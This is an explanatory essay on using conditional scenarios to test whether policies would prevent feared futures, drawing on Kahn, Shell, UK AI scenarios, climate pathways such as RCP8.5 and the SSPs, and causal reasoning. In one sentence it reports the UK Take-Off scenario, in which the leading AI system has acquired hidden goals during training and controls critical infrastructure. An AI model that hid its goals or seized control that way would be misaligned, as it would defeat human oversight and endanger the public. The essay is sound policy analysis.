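# Using conditional scenarios to evaluate whether policies would prevent feared futures

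## What is a conditional scenario, and what is it used for?

A scenario is a coherent description of a possible future and how it comes about, written without claiming that it will happen. A conditional scenario is one read as an if-then statement (if these conditions hold, this follows). Governments, companies and researchers write scenarios about wars, oil supply, climate change, pandemics and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Some only want a shared picture to plan from. Others take a feared scenario, one that ends in an outcome they want to avoid, and ask whether a particular policy would have prevented that outcome.

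The field has no single agreed definition of a scenario, as van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues noted in *An updated scenario typology* (2003) after some fifty years of practice. In *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios*, Hughes (2011) compared thirteen attempts to classify scenarios. Most of them treat a scenario as a succession of events through time, though some also include snapshots, which describe a future year but not the path to it. The path matters a great deal for testing a policy, because a policy can only intervene somewhere along it.

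The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, sketched the following feared scenario while building a set of AI scenarios in 2024 and 2025. AI systems become able to speed up AI research at least threefold. The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and no international treaty limits what either may build. Both governments then launch huge projects, or take over their domestic developers, to outrun each other. The Centre worries that such a race could lead to war between the two countries and to developers cutting corners on safety, among other things.

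Suppose a government is considering a law that requires AI developers to submit powerful models to outside testers before release. The government can use the scenario to ask three questions.

- Would the law still work in this future? The most dangerous systems might now sit inside state projects that never release anything. This is a stress test, a check on whether a policy still meets its aims if the scenario happens. New Zealand's Ministry for the Environment, in *Ways to apply climate scenarios*, also calls it wind-tunnelling.
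- Could the government respond once the race had begun? That depends on whether it has staff who would notice, legal powers to act and someone to telephone in Washington and Beijing. This is a preparedness test, and it examines institutions more than the law.
- Would the law have stopped the race, or stopped the race from ending in war? This is a prevention test: it asks whether a policy would stop a scenario's conditions or its outcome from arising. The name is less standard than "stress test".

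A policy can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. The testing law might work well during the race but do nothing to avert it. The scenario assumes that no treaty exists, so nobody can stress-test one without rewriting the scenario. But a treaty is an obvious candidate for the prevention test, and even one that would collapse within a week of a race starting may keep the race from starting.

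### Kahn and Wack

The practice of describing a disaster in order to avoid it owes much to Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force after the Second World War. Kahn borrowed the word "scenario" from the film industry. Hughes recounts that Kahn worked through nuclear conflicts in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) and *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962) to learn which civil preparations would let more people survive an attack (preparedness) and which diplomatic or political moves would inflame or calm a crisis (prevention). He left no procedure that others could repeat, but a passage from *The Year 2000* (1967), which he wrote with Anthony Wiener, comes closest. Toffler reprinted it in *The Futurists* (1972), and it is now online as Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*. In it, Kahn and Wiener describe a scenario as a hypothetical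 sequence of events that could plausibly lead to the situation being studied, which the analyst searches for "branching points dependent upon critical choices".

Pierre Wack brought the method into business at Royal Dutch Shell. He wrote in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts had served companies reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that their errors grew after that. In 1972 his team showed Shell's senior managers that no country had both ample oil reserves and a motive to pump them faster. Supply would therefore almost certainly tighten unless the importing nations cut their consumption together. Shell lobbied governments for such cuts and failed, but it could still get its own managers to stop planning as if oil would stay cheap. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell's planners had to some extent envisioned the crises that followed, but their scenarios were never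 really about prediction. Much of what outsiders know about the episode comes from Wack's own account.

### Scenarios, forecasts and conditional forecasts

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, often with a probability, such as a 4 per cent chance of war by 2040. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some other event occurs, such as a 60 per cent chance of war if the race begins. A scenario describes how the race would lead to the war. It need not include a probability, though a forecaster may add one. People confuse these often enough that DPMC, the department that serves New Zealand's prime minister and cabinet, lists the confusion among the method's limitations.

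With A for the condition and B for the bad outcome, the two kinds of forecast fit together as follows:

P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A) + P(B | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose, for illustration, that the race (A) has a 5 per cent chance of happening, and that war (B) has a 60 per cent chance if the race happens and a 1 per cent chance if it does not. The overall chance of war is then 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95, or about 4 per cent, and about three quarters of that comes from cases in which the race happens. A planner who ignored the race because it was unlikely would therefore miss most of the risk of war. A policy that ruled out the race would reduce the chance of war to about 1 per cent if it changed nothing else. That is a large assumption, and checking it requires causal analysis.

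"If A, then B" can be worth knowing even when A is unlikely, depending on how bad B is, how much of the risk of B depends on A, and what it would take to address A beforehand. Detailed scenarios are normally unlikely anyway, because each added detail is one more thing that could turn out otherwise. The Centre for Future Generations began with nine yes-or-no conditions, and the UK government also took a combinatorial approach to its AI scenarios for 2030. Nine such conditions allow 512 combinations. If all were equally likely, each would have a chance of about 0.2 per cent, yet one of them would have to happen. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting* likewise notes that a forecast based on a scenario may have a low probability of coming true, whereas other methods aim at the likely outcome.

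A scenario is not proved wrong if A never happens. Read strictly, "if A, then B" is false only if A happens and B does not. If the claim is merely that B is probable given A, even that outcome does not disprove it. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* observes that none of the nuclear wars Kahn imagined took place. Their absence neither supports nor undermines his reasoning about how such wars might start. His work may have helped to avert one. Hughes reports the view that Kahn's chief contribution to keeping the peace was his "escalation ladder", a chart of the steps between a low-level crisis and all-out war that governments could climb up or down. But one would also expect peace if the ladder had made no difference.

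A conditional scenario is not proved wrong if its condition never occurs, but that is no reason to believe it. In elementary logic, any statement "if A, then B" counts as true when A is false, so "if Portugal had annexed Spain in 1995, tea would have become free" would count as true. Users need a scenario to make a stronger claim, that A would bring about B. Since A has not happened, support for that claim has to come from a mechanism that people understand, similar past cases, a model, or the behaviour of people in an exercise.

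Kahn and Wiener answered an early form of this complaint, that scenarios may be so divorced from reality that they mislead. They replied that a scenario "is not used as a predictive device", that nobody can be sure what diverges from a future still unknown, and that critics should criticize particular scenarios rather than the method. This is a fair defense of the method, but it doesn't much help someone judge a particular scenario. For that, their rougher rule was that a scenario should start from a reasonable version of the present, and that the people in it should behave as analysts or policymakers expect such people to behave. They then loosened the rule because events that most observers would have found implausible keep happening.

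### What people use scenarios for, and what each use requires

Kahn and Wiener listed seven uses, including breaking the habit of assuming that the future will resemble the present, forcing analysts to deal with details they would otherwise skip, and supplying artificial case histories where real ones are scarce. DPMC lists more administrative uses: testing the robustness of existing policy, finding uncertainties to monitor, raising uncomfortable questions, and creating a shared understanding of threats and opportunities. Together, these lists cover most of the purposes below, and each purpose requires something different of the text.

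| Purpose | What the user wants | What the scenario must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Shared baseline | Several teams planning from the same assumptions about the future | Explicit assumptions, with dates and quantities where possible, that every team can adopt unchanged |
| Stress test | To know whether a policy still meets its aims | Difficult surroundings, described in the respects on which the policy depends |
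| Prevention test | To know whether a policy would stop the conditions or the outcome | A causal chain from the present to the outcome, with the decisions that could have gone otherwise |
| Contingency planning | To settle in advance who does what | A sequence of events in time, with what each responder knows and has to hand at each stage |
| Early warning | To notice that the scenario has begun | Observable signs that come early and that other futures would not also produce |
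| Challenge to received assumptions | To change how decision-makers see their situation | A story that contradicts what they expect and starts from facts they accept |

A scenario can work very well for one of these uses and poorly for another. In a stress test, the analyst can assume the bad future has already arrived and leave its origins vague, but a prevention test needs those origins because they are what a policy would act on. A scenario used as a shared baseline should stay fixed so that plans remain comparable, but a prevention test has to change it to see what follows.

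The Shell scenarios were strong on challenge and early warning. Their storyline described signs that would help managers recognise which path they were on. But the team could be so sure of its conclusion only because it treated the oil producers' motives as known and constant. Hughes points out that when every actor's behaviour is fixed, the user has little scope to prevent anything and can only prepare for it. That scope also depends on who the user is. The importing governments could have used the same analysis to decide whether to cut consumption. The Mont Fleur scenarios, which a mixed group of South African politicians, activists, academics and business people wrote during the transition from apartheid, focused on the actors' choices. Three of the four futures ended badly through political or economic failures and one went well, so readers could see which decisions led to each outcome.

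A less visible difficulty with large sets of scenarios is deciding which to leave out. The Centre for Future Generations has explained how it cut the 512 combinations down to about ten types by discarding those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. It dropped every US–China race without AI that accelerates AI research, because it thought governments would be unlikely to treat AI as a security priority without such gains. It also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) circulate without large-scale misuse. The team said it did this to keep the set manageable and because futures with misuse matter more to policymakers, not because futures without misuse are unlikely.

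Choosing scenarios this way is sensible for a planning document, but misleading for testing whether a policy would prevent a feared future. Within this set, a ban on AI that speeds up AI research would prevent every race. Every future with powerful open-weight models also includes misuse, so restricting those models is bound to look effective. The team had already removed the futures that could have shown otherwise in either case.

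Writers also describe terrible futures to recruit people to a cause. *Questions to Ask*, a guide for readers of forecasts, says that forecasts meant to influence the future are often utopias or dystopias, because extremes motivate people to join. Such a dystopia may well persuade, and it will usually name the policy that would prevent it. To test that policy, a reader needs to know what else might have prevented the outcome and whether it could have happened anyway, but a campaigner has little reason to include either.

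### The Börjeson typology and backcasting

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by the question their user is asking: what will happen, what can happen, or how a specific target can be reached. Each question has two types of scenario under it, which FoAM's *Scenario methods* lists by name.

- Predictive scenarios answer "what will happen?" They are either forecasts or what-if scenarios, which trace the consequences of some specified event.
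- Explorative scenarios answer "what can happen?" External ones concern developments outside the user's control, and strategic ones bring in the user's own possible actions.
- Normative scenarios answer "how can a target be reached?" Preserving ones get there by adjusting present arrangements, transforming ones by changing them.

Börjeson and colleagues admit that Kahn and Wiener would have refused to call a forecast a scenario. They include forecasts because many practitioners do.

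A stress test belongs with the external scenarios because it examines how a policy would perform if outside conditions became hostile. The prevention test is harder to classify. Its end point rests on a value judgement, as in a normative scenario, because someone has decided that this future should be avoided. But it follows the reasoning of a what-if or strategic scenario, introducing the policy and tracing its consequences.

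The closest relative of the conditional scenario is backcasting, the best-known normative method, in which the analyst chooses a desired future and works back to the present to find what would lead there. Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, proposed it for changes over 20 to 100 years, with a focus on environment and development. In his energy studies, the analyst first describes a future energy system in numbers, using assumptions about demand, the efficiency of technologies and sources of supply, and checks that supply and demand balance. The analyst then considers the social, environmental and political implications. In a definition that The Cynefin Co quotes, Robinson was concerned with how people can obtain desirable futures, regardless of which futures are likely. He objected to presenting forecasts as objective because this hides how far present political choices shape the result.

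A prevention test works backward, as backcasting does, from an end point that nobody wants, such as a war. The analyst asks what had to be in place just before the war, then what had to be in place before that, and continues back to a decision that somebody could take now. Backcasters have sometimes started from unwanted end points too, since Kok et al. (2011) describe backcasting scenarios as mostly either preferable and optimistic or disagreeable and pessimistic.

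The two exercises require very different amounts of proof, however. A backcaster can show that a low-carbon energy system is feasible by finding one workable path to it, but blocking one path to a war does not rule out the others. In the AI example, a treaty might remove the race, yet war could still break out over Taiwan for reasons that have little to do with AI. DPMC advises backcasters to map the range of potential futures in a separate exercise first, and warns that people remain prone to optimism even when they work backwards. Both points matter more for a feared future, because it can still come about by a path the analyst has overlooked.

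## How does a scenario serve as a shared baseline for planning?

Suppose the UK's finance ministry expects AI to eliminate few jobs, while its education department expects AI to take over most office work. Each could write a sensible plan for retraining workers, but it would be hard to tell which plan was better because they assume different futures. If both departments planned for the same scenario, the remaining differences between their plans would come from what the departments propose.

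The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published on 15 June, contains five accounts of how AI might develop by the end of the decade. In the foreword, Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, says she wants departments to use them as "a shared baseline" to make their long-term plans more consistent. The Office wrote the first edition, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), quickly in 2023 to inform the AI safety summit that the UK held that November.

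### How the Office built the scenarios

The Office began the first edition by listing 27 uncertainties and grouping them into five: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. It described two extreme outcomes for 2030 in each group, which gave 32 possible combinations. The team then compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted on these to help pick the final five combinations.

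For the 2026 edition, the Office kept most of this framework but separated job losses from AI adoption, since firms can use AI widely without replacing many workers. There are now six "critical uncertainties", and the Office now scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on each of them. It rewrote the narratives but kept many of the themes, and it replaced one scenario with a more favourable one, Augmented Growth.

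| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Each number marks a position between two plausible extremes for 2030, so a 1 on capability still means AI systems substantially more capable than today's. A paragraph or two of narrative accompanies each number. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and most jobs survive. In Transformation Economy, two American companies develop the systems most people rely on, and only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs. In Take-Off, the leading system acquired hidden goals during training and now controls critical infrastructure.

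Some of this is precise enough for two departments to adopt unchanged, but much of it is not. In Transformation Economy, for example, open-weight models lag about 18 months behind the best systems. The same scenario puts unemployment at "recession-era levels", which the finance ministry and the education department could easily take to mean different figures. The Office says that further modelling of the economic questions is under way. Slow Burn also has two different scores for access, a 3 in the narrative and a 2 in an annex comparing the two editions. This is a small slip, but it matters more in a baseline than it would elsewhere.

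The Government Office for Science does not assign probabilities to the scenarios. Doing so would have been difficult because it designed them to overlap and expects the real future to contain elements of each, so their probabilities would not add up to 100 per cent. A department can therefore use the scenarios to find where its plan would fail, but not to estimate the plan's average benefit.

The Office recommends backcasting, which means working backward from a preferred AI future to the steps that would lead to it. It also recommends testing policies against all five scenarios to see who gains and who loses in each, and testing plans against shocks, such as the failure of a policy everyone expected to work, a trend that stops, or an unexpected event.

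It also suggests using the scenarios for contingency planning and early warning. One of its questions for readers is whether a proposal would make certain scenarios more likely. This is a test of prevention, and a department would have to depart from the shared baseline to run it.

The health department's use of the scenarios shows how quickly a common baseline can turn into several. The department wanted to test its health and social care strategies, and decided that the question for its field was how the UK would deploy advanced AI and who would gain from it. It therefore took high capability as given and kept only the three scenarios with advanced AI (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off). It extended these further into the future and reinterpreted the remaining uncertainties. For example, "global cooperation" became partly a question of whether the UK builds its AI or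 buys it. The department then checked the results in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others.

The Office asks departments to adapt the scenarios this way, and the adapted versions are probably far more useful to a hospital planner than the originals. But a plan to rely heavily on AI in hospitals would never be tested against Slow Burn, the scenario in which AI disappoints. If another department kept Slow Burn and dropped Take-Off, both could truthfully say they had used the government's scenarios, but their results would not be comparable.

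### Leaving out the government's own policies

Both editions leave out any intervention by the UK government, an approach the Government Office for Science calls "policy off" in the first edition. This lets an analyst see what a policy does by comparing a future that has it with one that lacks it. If the baseline already included the policy, the comparison would show no effect. For example, if a scenario assumed that Britain already required outside testing of powerful AI models, adding a law that required it would change nothing in the scenario, even if the law worked well.

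A baseline shared across the whole government has to exclude every department's proposed policies, because any of them might need testing. Each department therefore tests its policy against a scenario in which no other department has done anything new. Suppose three departments each have a policy that would halve the damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks. Adding up the separate results, the three policies appear to remove 150 per cent of the damage. If they work independently of one another, together they remove 87.5 per cent, and the last one introduced contributes only 12.5 percentage points. Separate tests don't show this overlap, so somebody also has to test the policies together.

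The "policy off" baseline is closer to UK policy frozen at the time of writing than to an absence of policy. In Transformation Economy, welfare spending rises, income tax revenue falls and planning rules hold back the supply of computing power, all of which depends on much existing policy. Describing its principles for the first edition, the Office says it avoided imagining new regulations.

The Office admits that this is unrealistic, since a UK government is unlikely to do nothing before 2030. If AI pushed unemployment to recession levels, ministers would almost certainly respond somehow, so a new retraining scheme should be compared with a future that includes that response. Comparing it with a baseline in which the government does nothing credits the scheme with help that workers would have received anyway.

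The rule also affected which scenarios the first edition included. Most of the experts the Office consulted thought policy would be necessary to contain the risks of AI, so the Office left out any scenario that was largely benign. The edition's five scenarios are therefore not evidence that AI goes badly when governments stand aside, because the Office selected them on that assumption. The 2026 edition keeps the rule but includes Augmented Growth, in which the economy booms and unemployment stays stable, partly because other governments have acted.

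### Other governments' policies

All five narratives in the 2026 edition include measures by foreign governments. Trade controls limit access to AI inputs in Slow Burn, and export controls restrict the supply of computing power in Open Frontier. In Take-Off, the US government and leading US AI companies have formed a partnership that controls access to the best systems, and China has nationalised its AI sector. A global scenario could hardly leave out such measures, but some of them may depend on what the UK does.

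The clearest case is Augmented Growth, where allies "including the EU and Five Eyes nations" have agreed safety standards for the most capable systems. The Government Office for Science's own glossary lists the UK as a member of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. So the UK has presumably helped to set these standards, or at least accepted them, even though the scenario is supposed to contain no UK intervention.

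Suppose the foreign ministry wants to test a campaign for international safety standards. In Augmented Growth the standards already exist, so the campaign appears to achieve nothing, even though a similar campaign may have produced them. In Take-Off the standards are missing, so the ministry can at least ask whether its campaign would have helped. The results differ because the authors happened to include the standards in one scenario and not the other.

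In the Take-Off scenario, the US gives its Five Eyes partners limited access to its leading systems several months before the public. A UK law that angered Washington might end Britain's early access, but a team that treats the scenario as fixed would go on assuming it. The Office notes in Transformation Economy that access to the most advanced systems can depend on a country's alliances, and that this may constrain the country's policy choices.

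One remedy is to list the foreign measures that a policy could plausibly affect and run the test twice, first with those measures fixed and then with the reaction that seems most likely. If the policy succeeds only in the first run, its success depends on other governments not reacting that way.

### The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways

Climate researchers face the same problem and have quantified it in much more detail. Their baselines are the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines about how societies might develop over this century, with different assumptions about factors such as population, inequality and energy demand. Modellers first run a storyline without climate policy, then add a climate target and have the model search for a way to meet it. Because different teams start from the same storylines, they can compare what the target requires under each one.

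In 2018, Rogelj, Popp and colleagues examined in which of these worlds the 1.5 °C target could be met (*Scenarios towards limiting global-mean temperature increase below 1.5°C*). Six teams each used an integrated assessment model, a computer model linking energy, the economy and land use, to try to limit radiative forcing (the extra heating of the planet by greenhouse gases and other drivers) to 1.9 watts per square metre in 2100. At that level, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that warming in 2100 will be below 1.5 °C.

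| Pathway | Kind of world | Models that met the limit |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | Green growth | All 6 |
| SSP2 | Development along historical patterns | 4 |
| SSP3 | Regions that develop very differently | None |
| SSP4 | Deep inequality within and between countries | 1 of the 3 that tried |
| SSP5 | High energy demand, met largely with fossil fuels | 2 of the 4 that tried |

The teams had expected SSP3 to fail because models could not meet even a weaker limit of 2.6 watts in that scenario. In SSP4, the weaker limits were fairly easy to meet, but two models could not meet the stricter one because poorer countries had little control over emissions from land and richer countries were less willing to accept carbon capture and storage.

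These counts are not probabilities, because the models are simplifications that a few teams built on partly different assumptions. One success in three attempts does not mean that an unequal world has a one-in-three chance of success. As Rogelj and colleagues point out, something feasible in a model may be infeasible in reality, and the reverse. Their models assume broad social acceptance and growing global cooperation. On the other hand, the cost of renewable energy has fallen faster than even optimistic scenarios from twenty years earlier projected.

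Carbon Brief's *New scenarios show how the world could limit warming to 1.5C* notes that in all the runs that meet the limit, warming still passes 1.5 °C in the 2040s, then falls to about 1.3 or 1.4 °C by 2100.

The comparison has a difficulty similar to the one with the safety standards in Augmented Growth. In SSP1, people eat less meat and waste less food, and the population returns to 7 billion by 2100, all before the modellers add any climate policy. As a result, pasture shrinks by 1 to 11 per cent by 2050 in the baseline alone. Real governments might well need policies to bring about these changes, so the "no policy" run already includes some of what climate policy would aim to achieve.

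The teams also assumed that near-term climate policy would be less effective in the other pathways than in SSP1. The table therefore compares worlds that differ in both social conditions and policy effectiveness, so readers can't tell how much of SSP1's success comes from its social conditions alone. The result is still useful to planners. It suggests that a government serious about limiting warming to 1.5 °C should care about inequality and energy demand as well as carbon prices, because a policy that works in SSP1 may be unworkable in SSP4.

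The choice of pathway also changes the carbon price. The models needed an average price of about 50 to 165 dollars a tonne in SSP2, discounted to 2010, and a price roughly 35 to 65 per cent lower in SSP1. Countries had to avoid about twice as much carbon dioxide in SSP5 as in SSP1.

### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

Before the SSPs, climate researchers used four Representative Concentration Pathways, which describe levels of forcing without a social storyline. The highest, RCP8.5, reaches 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. Scientists developed it as a high-emissions scenario, but scientific and popular writers came to call it "business as usual" (Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, 2021), which suggests that it is the future to expect if nobody does anything new.

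Hausfather and Peters (2020), in the *Nature* comment *Emissions*, asked their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, and argued that "more-realistic baselines make for better policy". Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, replied the same day that the comment was itself misleading. He likened it to an earlier essay by Hausfather, which put warming under business as usual at about 3 °C, when people citing past projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) typically gave 3 to 5 °C. Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual", as the IPCC had already suggested, but thought that doing so would not resolve any substantive issue.

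Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended the RCP8.5 pathway itself, arguing that it tracks cumulative carbon dioxide emissions well. Critics answered that, by the same method, two intermediate scenarios from the newer SSP family matched near-term emissions much better than the highest one did. In *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) maintained that RCP8.5 is "neither problematic nor misleading".

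Both sides can be partly right, because people use the pathway for different purposes. An engineer designing a sea wall may want to know whether it would hold in a very hot century, and for that test it hardly matters how likely such a century is. But someone estimating how much a climate policy achieves will subtract the outcomes under the policy from the baseline, so any exaggeration in the baseline may inflate the estimate.

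How much the choice of baseline matters depends on the policy. For example, emissions in 2050 might be 100 units a year in one baseline and 60 in a milder one.

- A cap of 40 units removes 60 units from the first baseline and only 20 from the second.
- A tax that cuts emissions by a quarter removes 25 units from the first and 15 from the second.
- Closing a group of power stations that emit 10 units removes 10 from either. But if the damage rises with the square of emissions, the closure still prevents about 1.7 times as much damage on the darker baseline.

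The more pessimistic baseline makes all three policies look more beneficial, most of all the cap, because its end point is fixed. The cap also looks more expensive because there is more to remove, and in some models it may look impossible, as the 1.5 °C target did in two of the four models run with SSP5. Both opponents and supporters of a policy can therefore use a pessimistic baseline to argue their case.

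The climate community changed its baselines in 2026. On 7 April, Van Vuuren et al. (2026) published the design of the scenarios for CMIP7, the next round of coordinated climate modelling. They judged that emissions at the level of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. The new set has seven scenarios, and the highest is lower than its predecessor, according to *New Global Climate Scenarios* from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency. The reduction has since grown. In July, Pielke Jr. (2026), a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, reported in *The Retreat Continues* that the highest of the final scenarios has less than half of RCP8.5's carbon dioxide.

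The *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* from the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) reports that the lowest scenario has also changed and no longer stays below 1.5 °C. Harvey (2026), in *The worst-case climate scenario is gone*, quotes van Vuuren saying that "we are in a much worse situation than we were in 15 years ago". WCRP says that warming in the new highest scenario could still exceed 4 °C by 2100, because scientists are unsure how strongly the climate responds to emissions. The sea-wall engineer can therefore still test against extreme warming.

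The new set has no single baseline, which matters more for testing policies. Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* describes the usual practice of choosing a handful of scenarios that span the plausible outcomes. In *CMIP7 emissions scenarios out for IPCC AR7*, a forum summary of that explainer, MatthewDahlhausen (2026) says that the scenarios now represent less, current or more climate policy, and that the medium one continues current policy and reaches about 2.9 °C. Such a reference can help estimate what the next policy would add, but it cannot show what past climate policy achieved because it already includes that policy. In *New global emission scenarios*, Utrecht University, where van Vuuren works, says it expects the scenarios to feed into the IPCC report due in 2028 or 2029, so this choice of reference will matter for years.

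The scenario's retirement soon became political. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, recounts that the US president declared that the United Nations had admitted its projections were wrong. That claim treats a scenario as a forecast and overlooks one of the stated reasons for the retirement, that governments adopted climate policies. A feared future can become implausible partly because people acted to avoid it. The retirement doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to policy.

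The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American advocacy group, makes the more specific charge in *RCP8.5* that the pathway misinformed numerous costly regulations. This could be true of any regulation whose benefits were estimated using RCP8.5. An analyst could test the charge for a particular regulation by redoing its appraisal with a milder baseline and checking whether the benefits still exceed the costs.

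### Which scenarios get into the set

A set of scenarios can mislead even if each one is reasonable. In the mid-2000s the US government used 15 National Planning Scenarios to work out which capabilities the country needed for emergencies. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, report that 12 of the 15 were related to terrorism, citing the Target Capabilities List that the Department of Homeland Security published in 2007. They think this skewed the list towards terrorism at the expense of other threats.

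Suppose planners rank capabilities by how many scenarios call for them. A capability useful only against terrorists could score up to 12, while one useful only in the other emergencies could score no more than 3, regardless of how likely an attack or a flood is. Leaving out likelihoods doesn't prevent this because, as Mengesha and colleagues observe, a set without explicit weights is still weighted by the mix of scenarios it contains.

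The count alone does not show that the US prepared badly. Officials may have wanted that emphasis after the attacks of September 2001, and many capabilities serve more than one purpose. A hospital that can treat hundreds of casualties from a bomb can also treat them from an earthquake. The skew does the most harm to capabilities needed only in the neglected emergencies.

The same mistake is possible with the UK's five AI scenarios. Progress slows in two, continues in two and takes off in one. A team that reports success in "four scenarios out of five" gives each scenario equal weight, but the Government Office for Science never said they were equally likely. The Office does encourage some counting when it suggests giving priority to actions that are common to more than one scenario.

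The set also ties some uncertainties together. Take-Off, the only scenario with the highest score for capability, has the lowest score for security. In the first edition, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety, but the Office merged it with a less safe scenario and lowered the safety score to 1 because it believes that safety measures tend to lag behind capability. As with the races that the Centre for Future Generations left out, the omission favours one kind of policy, since slowing AI down from the highest capability level will now always appear to improve security. A team testing such a policy would have to write its own scenario in which AI is both highly capable and safe.

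Sets of scenarios also become outdated. Mengesha and colleagues complain that the National Planning Scenarios kept shaping the American list long after the threats had changed. The UK has revised its AI scenarios much sooner, which makes the editions somewhat harder to compare. The first edition's AI "Wild West" scenario scored 3 for capability, but its closest successor, Open Frontier, scores 1 because the Office now wants it to represent a slowdown. A department that tested a policy against the old scenario would have to repeat the test with the new one before comparing the result with anything from the new edition.

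## What would show that a policy prevents a feared future?

Once a department has a baseline, it can compare that future with one in which its policy exists. If it then says that the policy prevents some feared outcome, it is making a claim about cause: the outcome is less likely because of the policy. With H for the outcome, the policy's effect is

P(H | do(policy)) − P(H | do(no policy))

The "do" notation, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone imposes the policy from outside, regardless of what would normally lead a government to adopt it. Without the "do", P(H | policy) is the chance of the outcome in futures where the policy exists for whatever reason, which is what a conditional forecast gives. Governments may sign arms treaties mainly when they already get on well, in which case war would be rare among signatories even if the treaties did nothing to prevent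 it.

The same caution applies to the earlier AI example, where ruling out the race cut the invented chance of war from about 4 to 1 per cent. In many of the futures without a race, the two governments may trust each other. A treaty between governments that distrust each other would not reduce their distrust.

Few policies could reduce the chance of a war or a pandemic to zero, so in practice "prevents" usually means "makes much less likely".

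### Five requirements

To show that a policy prevents an outcome, an analyst has to show five things:

1. Governments adopt the policy before the branch point, the moment after which a different decision leads to a different future.
2. The people and organisations it binds comply with it.
3. It removes a condition that the outcome needs.
4. No other route leads to the same outcome.
5. It does not create a comparable harm.

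A policy can fail just because it takes effect too late. Suppose the feared future begins when a developer publishes an open-weight model that can help people design pathogens. A law requiring outside tests before release would have to be in force by that day. If it took effect a month later, it could still stop the next model, but nobody could recall the copies people had already downloaded. The effect of a policy also differs from the effect of campaigning for it. The formula above assumes the policy is adopted, but someone deciding whether to spend five years lobbying for a law also needs to know how likely it is to pass in time.

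Analysts can easily assume that a policy will be obeyed, but compliance is hard to check. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans such weapons, and then secretly ran a vast programme to make them. An analyst who assumed that members of a treaty obey it would have wrongly concluded that this danger was gone. Incentives also matter, because a law that makes AI developers pay for the damage they cause will not make a firm much more careful if the firm expects to go bankrupt before it pays.

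Even if everyone obeys a policy, the feared outcome may still happen because it didn't depend on what the policy removed. Some American experts think that the US should have pressed Taiwan harder to prepare its defences against China. In *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) tried to estimate how much difference those experts should expect this to have made. They interviewed 15 specialists, read many others, and sorted opinion into four schools according to how aggressive and how capable each considers China. They estimated what probability each school would give to five possible futures, and how those probabilities would change under four changes to history. For the school most in favour of Taiwanese military spending, better preparation lowered the estimated chance of China lashing out militarily within ten years from 39 to 32 per cent.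 Removing the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which diverted American resources from Asia, lowered the estimated chance of an attempt to seize Taiwan by only 3 percentage points.

If these beliefs are right, Taiwan's weak defences add to the danger, but the danger would exist without them. That is very uncertain. The percentages come from a pilot study and are the researchers' own estimates of what other people think, and Scoblic and colleagues report that almost all the changes were within the margin of error. The percentages are a useful measure of how consistent a set of beliefs is, but China's actual response could have been quite different. A 7-point fall in the risk of war would also be well worth having.

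Many historical events may have been able to come about by other routes. In 1965 the Vietcong attacked an American base at Pleiku, and people often cite this as an important cause of the American escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would have come along soon. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, points out that the next one could have been another unpredictable attack, or an American provocation meant to justify escalation.

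Levy makes a similar point about 1914. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argues that if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived, Russia's growing power would have forced the German army to give up its offensive war plan by 1917, making a world war much less likely. Levy finds this future so plausible that he thinks German leaders would have foreseen it too, which would have given them a strong reason to fight sooner. Anyone planning to block one route to war should therefore ask who wanted war and what they would do next.

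Finally, a policy may prevent the feared outcome but cause another that is about as bad. A government that feared a rival's AI system could bomb the data centres used to train it, which might start a nuclear war. Convergence Analysis, a group that researches AI governance, gives two less obvious cases. Advanced AI might help humanity survive other threats, so the policy that most reduces the risk from AI may not be the one that most reduces total risk. A limited AI accident might also act as a warning, so preventing it could leave society less prepared for a larger one. This is a poor argument for allowing accidents, but analysts do have to consider outcomes beyond the one the scenario describes.

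### Preventing, delaying and softening

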